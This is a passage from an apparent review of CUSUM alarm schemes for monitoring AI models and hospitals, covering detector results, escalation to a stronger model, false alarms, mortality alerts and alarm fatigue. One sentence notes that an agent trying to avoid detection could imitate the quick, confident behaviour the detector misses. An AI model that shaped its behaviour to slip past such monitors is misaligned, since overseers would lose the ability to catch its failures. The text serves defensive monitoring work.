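|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
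| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA was ahead at the looser limits and slightly behind the text-only CUSUM at the strictest. At 20%, even a fixed step limit beat the text-only CUSUM. Failed runs tend to be long, so a step limit captures much of the available evidence, and a CUSUM on one weak signal adds little to it. The comparison is slightly unfair to CURA, because it was tested on runs that were not used to set its threshold, while the other two were tested on runs that were used to set theirs. But there were only 71 failures, and CURA's lead over the step limit at 20% was about six of them.

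To test escalation, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks in two ways. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, planned every task from the start. In the second, the original agent worked alone until CURA's CUSUM crossed the threshold for the 20% limit. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the task and recent steps and either gave a short correction or made the agent replan, at most twice per task.

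The alarm triggered help in 38 of the 70 reruns, and this arm recovered 23 tasks. The arm that always used the stronger planner also recovered 23. Both arms recovered the same 17 tasks, and each recovered six that the other did not. Some of these recoveries can be explained without the help, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt. Kumar and colleagues say that 13 changed outcomes in each arm are consistent with ordinary variation between reruns.

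The equal totals also do not show that the alarm chose the right tasks. The two arms differed in both the kind of help and which tasks received it, and help in the middle of a task may work better than a new plan at the start. If the researchers had picked 38 tasks at random for the stronger planner, they could have expected 12.5 recoveries. They did not run the more informative comparison, which would give mid-task help to 38 tasks picked at random.

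Using only failed tasks also doesn't show the harm done by false alarms. The same threshold flagged 46 of the 290 tasks the agent had solved. Kumar and colleagues reran these with the same kind of help, and eight failed. In use, the scheme would therefore gain 23 tasks and lose eight, raising the share solved from 80.3% to 84.5%. More than half of the 84 calls for help would go to tasks the agent had already solved alone, but the scheme still solves more tasks overall because an unnecessary call usually does no harm.

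When Kumar and colleagues used a harsher response and stopped the agent at each alarm, with a threshold that gave 10% false alarms, they saved 27% of the steps, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. The same detector can improve or worsen a system's results, depending on what an alarm triggers. This supports using a mild first tier, at least when a late correction is still possible.

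At the 10% limit, the detector found 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent usually acted quickly and confidently, without the repetition or hesitation that would have raised the sum. An agent trying to avoid detection could imitate this behavior, and Kumar and colleagues make no claim about such agents. As with KAISEN, the threshold did not transfer. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, so the operator would have to set the threshold again after every such upgrade.

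### Natural changes, late labels and human reviewers

A researcher who introduces a change also chooses what kind of change it is. Nagaraj chose a direction of change that would show up in the divergence, and Prathapan and colleagues chose an abrupt shift in a single measure. Natural changes may overlap, or begin so gradually that they have no definite starting point. Kakati's decline and CURA's failures occurred naturally, and in both studies the detectors missed a large share of them.

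Planted changes are also much more common than real changes would be in use. Every KAISEN run contains one, so the experiment cannot show what proportion of alarms would be real in use. The mammogram detector raises one false alarm per 285 days. If a real change came once every 1,000 days, the clinic would investigate three or four false alarms for every real one, however quickly the detector responds to a planted filter.

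In most of these experiments, the correct labels are also available immediately. Prathapan and colleagues knew that every mammogram was free of cancer, and their detector took about four days to flag the change. A clinic may need a year or more of follow-up to confirm that a negative result was correct, in addition to the detection delay. One of KAISEN's 16 tasks is to predict readmission within 30 days, so a real hospital could not finish measuring performance for a window until a month after discharging its last patient. Nagaraj's divergence and CURA's signals avoid this wait because they need no labels, but an alarm from either still has to be checked against outcomes.

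The human response is the least tested part of a tiered scheme. In CURA, the helper was another AI model, which responded to every alarm immediately, even after false ones. People may respond differently. In FAMOS, four readers at each trust reviewed AI results on ten occasions over three months, and at one trust they became more likely to accept the results over time. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A Tier 3 approver could develop the same habit after a long series of successful shadow tests. An organisation could check for this by planting a change in a copy of its live data, without warning the reviewers, and timing how long they take to act.

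## Monitoring schemes in use, chiefly in hospitals

People have long acted on CUSUM alarms in hospitals. English regulators have received alerts about high death rates since 2007, and the Australian state of Queensland uses similar charts with more than one level of response. These schemes monitor hospital care, but their operators face the same practical questions as the owner of an AI model: how to compare easy cases with hard ones, how many alarms staff can investigate, and when to stop accepting reassuring explanations.

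### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A hospital that admits sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusted for this by giving each patient their own expected risk, and FAMOS later did the same for chest X-rays.

Suppose a patient's expected risk of death is p, and the chart looks for an increase in the odds of death by a factor R. The odds p/(1 - p) then become Rp/(1 - p), which corresponds to a probability of Rp/(1 - p + Rp). Dividing the new probability of each outcome by the old one and taking the logarithm gives the patient's score:

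- Death: ln(R/(1 - p + Rp))
- Survival: -ln(1 - p + Rp)

For example, a surgeon whose patients normally have a 2% risk of death takes on 100 patients with a 20% risk, and 20 of them die, as expected. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, each death adds 0.51 and each survival subtracts 0.18. These scores total -4.4, so the running sum tends to stay near its floor of zero. A chart that still assumed a 2% risk would add 0.67 for each death and subtract only 0.02 for each survival. It would rise by about 12 and wrongly signal poor performance.

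The adjustment depends on what the records contain. If they omit an illness, a hospital that treats it looks worse than it is. A hospital that records more illnesses per patient raises its expected deaths and so looks better, even if its patients are no sicker.

### Bristol, Shipman and hindsight

Two British scandals prompted much of this monitoring. Babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998.

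In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the old records. They found that it could have raised an alarm in Bristol after a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. The test showed no significant deviation for a team of London heart surgeons.

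The dates also depend on the error rates the investigators accept. If they limit the chances of a false alarm and a miss to 1% each, Wald's approximation gives an alarm threshold of ln(99), or about 4.6. At 0.1% each, the threshold is about 6.9, and the alarm comes later.

Hindsight makes the method look more useful than it would have been at the time. An investigator who knows that Shipman was a murderer has a reason to prefer the comparison that puts the alarm in 1985, but an official in 1985 would have had no such reason. The official would also have had no data. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, point out that death rates for individual family doctors had never been available. The timing suggests that Bristol lacked a national benchmark, which no choice of chart could have supplied.

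A retrospective test of one guilty doctor also doesn't show how often the charts would flag innocent ones. Researchers at Imperial College London therefore ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve charts crossed the alarm threshold of 3, including Shipman's. A substantial share of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients occurred in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. At that false-alarm rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have put about 300 innocent doctors under suspicion in seven years, or around 40 a year.

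The doctors' death rates may really have been higher than the expected rates used in the charts, so these 11 alarms were not necessarily statistical errors. A longer ARL would do little to prevent such alarms, because the difference persists. Only better risk adjustment or an investigation can show whether a high death rate reflects care-home work or murder. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend a cautious, staged investigation that starts by looking for an explanation.

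Without a rule agreed in advance, a hospital has to improvise. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants over concern that more patients were dying. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. If each patient had an expected risk of 15%, a CUSUM chart designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death would have risen by about 4.1 over those ten operations. This is strong evidence, but weaker than the comparison with the national average makes it seem, because people tend to notice a run of ten operations when it contains many deaths. A CUSUM threshold set in advance takes this selection into account.

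### England's mortality alerts

From 2007, two CUSUM systems monitored English hospitals, one run by the national regulator and one by Imperial College London. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes the regulator's system, which converts each hospital result into standard deviations above the expected value and tests for a shift of two.

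They cite an earlier suggestion of two thresholds on the log-likelihood scale, 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm, which is a direct precedent for Nagaraj's use of a single statistic with h1 and h2. Siegmund's formula gives a chart with quarterly readings about one false alert in 25 years and one false alarm in 190 years. These rates are for a single chart, but the regulator had about 1,200 groups of patients and 160 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals), so it could potentially scan nearly 200,000 charts. If all of them were active, even the higher threshold would produce around 260 false alarms a quarter.

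The regulator therefore converted each CUSUM statistic into a p-value, the probability of a value at least that high when nothing has changed, and set the threshold at 0.001. Spiegelhalter and colleagues had first tried thresholds that adapted to the data to limit the share of signals that were false, but these were hard to justify to a general audience because they kept changing. Limiting that share to 10% usually led to a threshold near 0.001, so they fixed it at that value. After the regulator combined small groups of patients, the system generated about 30 alerts a quarter.

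The regulator then looked for innocent explanations, such as recording errors, before contacting a hospital. It pursued 42 of the 85 alerts it received between August 2007 and July 2008. Most hospitals answered satisfactorily or made improvements. The best-known exception was Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which had triggered alerts for several conditions on both systems since mid-2007 and repeatedly attributed them to how it coded patients' illnesses. An investigation that began in March 2008 found a sustained excess of deaths and serious organisational failures.

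Spiegelhalter and colleagues later plotted the trust's stroke deaths. The chart crossed the lower threshold of 3 between July and September 2007 and the upper threshold of 5 between January and March 2008. An investigation triggered by the upper threshold on stroke deaths alone would therefore have started no earlier than the actual one. The regulator decided to investigate based on alerts for several conditions combined with the trust's poor answers. A tiered scheme that tests one statistic at a time would miss this combination.

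Separate charts also compared the trust with its own past and with other hospitals. A comparison with the past detects deterioration but misses a hospital that was always bad, which a comparison with others can flag at once. Similarly, an organisation that monitors a model only against the model's own baseline will not detect that it was poor from the start.

### What investigators found after the alerts

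Imperial's system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute trust in England. It sets each threshold so that a chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, or an ARL of about 1,000 years. Across roughly 135 trusts, this still results in around 16 false alarms a year.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the rest, mainly because they involved fewer than five expected deaths or repeated an alert from the previous nine months. The regulator, by then called the Care Quality Commission (CQC), received copies of all of them.

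Cecil and colleagues then examined the CQC's files on 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The CQC asked for an investigation in 154 cases, and in 140 of these the trust reviewed patients' notes. The table shows the conclusions for all 154.

| Conclusion | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in care and in coding | 55 | 36% |
| Problems in coding only | 22 | 14% |
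| Unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement required | 17 | 11% |
| No review, or no cause given | 6 | 4% |

Trusts found care they could improve in 69% of cases. In 25%, they thought the failings might have affected patient outcomes. By the time the CQC closed the cases, 77% had led to an acceptable action plan.

The 69% is not the share of alerts that were correct, because reviewers who know about an alert look harder for faults, and nobody reviewed notes from hospitals without alerts for comparison. Cecil and colleagues cite an estimate from other research that about 5% of hospital deaths are potentially avoidable. The median review covered 24 patients. If all 24 had died and each death had a 5% chance of being avoidable, reviewers would find at least one avoidable death 71% of the time, with or without an alert. Testers who examine enough outputs will likewise find mistakes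 in any AI model, so a Tier 2 test needs the same number of outputs from the approved version for comparison.

The table also weakens Mid Staffordshire's excuse. Of the 77 cases with coding problems, 55 also had problems in care, so evidence of bad data alone should not close an investigation.

Trusts reported problems in care in 75% of cases with a single alert, but in only 52% of those with two or more alerts for the same condition within a year. The earlier proposal to send a second alarm to Tier 3 is based on the opposite expectation, that repeated alerts are more likely to indicate a problem. But there were only 27 repeated cases, and a trust that has just investigated a condition may have less left to report. The difference is large enough to justify checking how repeated alarms turn out, but it doesn't yet justify ignoring them.

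The process was slow. The median time from crossing the threshold to sending the letter was 15 weeks, and the median case then stayed open for another 23 weeks.

### Whether the alerts reduced deaths

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, followed 172 of the alerts to see what happened to mortality. The ratios in the last column were calculated for this report from their monthly averages. A ratio of 1 means deaths matched the number expected given the patients' risks.

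| Period | Deaths per month | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 months before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 7 to 9 months before | 2.64 | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| 4 to 6 months before | 3.00 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| Last 3 months, including the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| First 3 months after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 4 to 6 months after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| 7 to 9 months after | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
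| 10 to 12 months after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

Cecil and colleagues estimate that the relative risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. The ratios in the table fall by only about 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The larger figure is probably due to their statistical model, which compares the risk after the alert with what it would have been if the earlier 5% monthly rise had continued.

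The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the alerts caused the fall. Most of the fall came in the first three months, before the typical letter arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the deaths themselves and acted early. Changes in recording explain little, because hospitals' corrections to their data slightly raised the relative risk in the two conditions the researchers checked.

The main rival explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A chart is most likely to cross its threshold after an unusually bad few months, so the next few months will usually look better even if nobody does anything. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could account for 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts in the period. Regression to the mean also affects real alerts, because a hospital with a lasting problem is more likely to trigger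 one when bad luck adds to it. The study left out repeat alerts, so it may also have excluded some problems that persisted.

The evaluation therefore cannot show whether the alerts saved lives. A comparison group would help, and the operators could create one by delaying a random half of the least serious letters by six months. An AI developer could do this more easily by randomly assigning borderline Tier 2 alarms to immediate or later testing. Without such a comparison, a model's recovery after an alarm does not show that the response worked.

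### Queensland's tiers

Queensland's scheme is the closest hospital precedent for a tiered trigger. *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals* (Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker, 2007) describes how the state reformed its oversight of hospitals after a scandal at Bundaberg Hospital. The editorial *Performance monitoring in Australia and England* highlights the explicit protocol for action that came with the new charts.

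The scheme uses a variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which adds up the differences between each patient's predicted and actual outcomes. If 100 patients each have a 10% risk of death and 14 die, the display shows four excess deaths. Doctors can read this more easily than a sum of log-likelihood ratios. But the total can fall below zero, so several good years can hide a recent decline. Queensland avoids this by using a CUSUM to decide when to raise a flag and drawing its limits on the display, a technique that Spiegelhalter and colleagues say is widely used there.

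The distinction affects performance as well as presentation. In simulations reported in *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) found that a risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than a VLAD.

Duckett and colleagues report that the first version covered 31 clinical indicators at 87 public and private hospitals, which together handled 83% of the state's hospital activity. The hospitals received new charts every month. A flag at the 30% level led to a local investigation, and about a third of hospitals had one within three years. More serious cases went to a state-wide review. For three of the indicators, about one in five hospitals accumulated enough excess deaths to reach that review.

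The 30% appears to be the increase above the expected rate that the limit is meant to detect. If so, Queensland's tiers depend on the size of the change, whereas Nagaraj's depend on the amount of evidence for a change of one size. Queensland's flags also depend on evidence, however, since Queensland Health's *Patient Safety and Quality Glossary Factsheet* defines a level 3 flag as a result that is "highly statistically significantly different from the State average".

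Local reviews sometimes found that the records were at fault. *An improvement focus in public reporting* describes a review at Gold Coast Hospital that followed a flag for complications after keyhole gallbladder surgery and found poor documentation in patients' charts. The director of surgery then worked with the hospital's coding educator to improve the documentation. Queensland publishes such summaries to shift attention from which hospitals are below average to what they are doing about it.

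The state also reviews the hospitals' answers. Queensland Health reports that in 2014-15 it formally reviewed every response to a significant negative result on the displays and other national safety indicators, meeting its 100% target. The second level of the process therefore worked administratively, but the figure doesn't measure how many reviews found a real problem or how many patients benefited. The scheme is still in force under a 2024 Queensland Health guideline, which supports mandatory requirements for reviewing and reporting flags.

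Two features would suit model governance. Clinical Excellence Queensland says that clinical experts helped develop the indicators and regularly review them. The people who have to respond to a flag therefore have a say in what triggers it. The charts also have upper and lower limits, so they flag unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. An unexpectedly good result may show a hospital worth copying, or it may be the first sign that someone has stopped recording complications.

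### Evidence from AI models in use

FAMOS and the University of California study replayed stored records, and Nagaraj's trigger has run only in simulation. None of them shows how an organisation would respond to a tiered CUSUM alarm on a model in use.

Models in use change in ways that a CUSUM might detect. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a prediction model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time, a smaller share of its warnings proved correct and false positives increased. The paper cites this as an example of drift rather than a test of an alarm system, so it doesn't show how soon a chart would have detected the decline or what staff would have done.

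Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose something close to a tiered scheme. It traces a problem from the data through the model's output, the clinician's response and the resulting decision to any harm. Each stage has an indicator, a responsible person, a condition for escalation and a response. For example, if performance falls below a limit set by the hospital, the hospital may restrict the model, test it again, return to an earlier version or suspend it. They describe these controls as testable safeguards, not a validated standard, and say there is still limited evidence that governance reduces harm to patients.

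The choice of monitored quantity also matters. At 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final records. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. Separate CUSUMs on the recommendations, the records and the patients' outcomes could therefore give different results for the same system. A chart of outcomes alone might not signal while clinicians were correcting the model's errors, and the hospital would learn of the problem only when clinicians stopped correcting them.

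### From hospitals to AI models

The same risk-adjustment arithmetic applies to AI models, but the chart may test something different. On a hospital's mortality chart, a statistical model supplies the expected risks and the chart tests the hospital's performance. If the AI model under test supplies those risks, the chart also tests the model's predictions. An excess of deaths could then mean that either the model or the care has deteriorated, and the chart would not show which. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the results with an independent risk model and allow for treatments that the AI model prompted.

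The expected risks also need regular updating. Imperial re-estimates its risk model every year from the latest ten years of data because hospital mortality in England has long been falling. With an old risk model, the expected number of deaths would be too high and the charts would raise too few alarms. A bank that judged new loans against default rates from a recession would have the same problem.

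AI models usually produce cases much faster than hospitals do. Patient groups in the English evaluation averaged about 45 admissions and two expected deaths a month. By the approximations used earlier, a chart with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm needs around 460 patients, or ten months, to detect a doubling of the risk of death. Staff who check 400 AI outputs a day would check that many in little more than a day.

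Investigations are harder to speed up. An English case typically took about nine months from crossing the threshold to the end of the CQC's inquiry. A model that updates daily would go through some 270 versions in that time, so an organisation has to save the version and the data that triggered the alarm.

Unlike a hospital, an AI developer often knows the date of a possible change. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received software updates. When the date is known, testing the old and new versions on the same cases will usually be quicker than waiting for a CUSUM to rise. The CUSUM is more useful for unannounced changes, such as a new mix of patients or a vendor's update to its model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that an underlying model may change while the product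 keeps its name.

Rarely used models resemble small hospitals in that both provide few cases to monitor. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated CUSUM charts for German hospitals that treated 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. Most charts for the smallest hospitals failed to detect a deterioration within the year. With the most favourable settings, charts for a large hospital detected more than 99% of deteriorations when the type of failure was common.

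Automatic threshold setting can fail when bad outcomes are rare. For a small hospital with low-risk patients, it set the threshold at zero, so the chart raised an alarm at every patient. The likely reason is that with seven patients at a risk of about 0.5%, fewer than 4% of simulated years contain a bad outcome. The sum stays at zero in more than 95% of simulated years, so a rule that permits false alarms in 5% of years gives a threshold of zero. An organisation that sets thresholds automatically for hundreds of models should check for such cases before switching the detectors on.

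England's experience with 200,000 possible charts may be a better guide to AI monitoring than any single-chart example. A company with 50 models, 20 measures per model and 10 groups of users would have 10,000 charts. If each had an ARL of 250 days, the company would receive about 40 false alarms a day. At Imperial's rate of 0.1% a year, it would receive about ten a year. But because the threshold would be stricter, detecting a shift of one standard deviation in daily, normally distributed readings would take about 21 days on average instead of 7.8. The company could avoid some of this delay by running fewer charts.

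The mortality charts need no extra work from clinicians because English hospitals record deaths routinely. Deciding whether an AI-written note omitted something important takes judgment, so somebody has to read the note. An AI judge could label notes quickly, but the same perspective on clinical AI cites an evaluation in which AI judges instructed to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. Labels from clinicians would arrive more slowly, but they would still allow an alarm, though a late one.

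### Staff who tire of alarms

Imperial's designers chose a very low false-alarm rate because they expected frequent false alarms to erode confidence in the system. Research on hospital alerts supports this expectation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications were repeated, and users of a computer-aided colonoscopy system responded less to its prompts as procedures went on. Filtering alerts only partly solves the problem, because it can reduce the number that reach physicians while passing the work to someone else.

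These alerts concern individual patients and may arrive many times a day. An approver in a well-designed scheme would see far fewer alarms, so the decline may be smaller. But the English files contain a possible sign of it even at a low alert rate. The CQC pursued 79% of alerts from trusts with no alert for the same condition in the previous 12 months, but only 44% of the remaining alerts. The difference could reflect fatigue or a sensible decision not to open a second inquiry into the same problem. The files rarely show which, because in 62% of cases they record no reason for pursuing or closing the alert.

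A model's owner can set the alarm threshold based on how many alarms staff have time to investigate. If a team can handle two a week, or about 100 a year, and wants to spend no more than half of its time on false alarms, it can run 10,000 charts that each have a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per year. The team should record why it closed each alarm and how long the investigation took. If it begins to close repeated alarms faster and with less explanation, the owner should reduce the number of charts or add staff, because the alarms are no longer being investigated properly.
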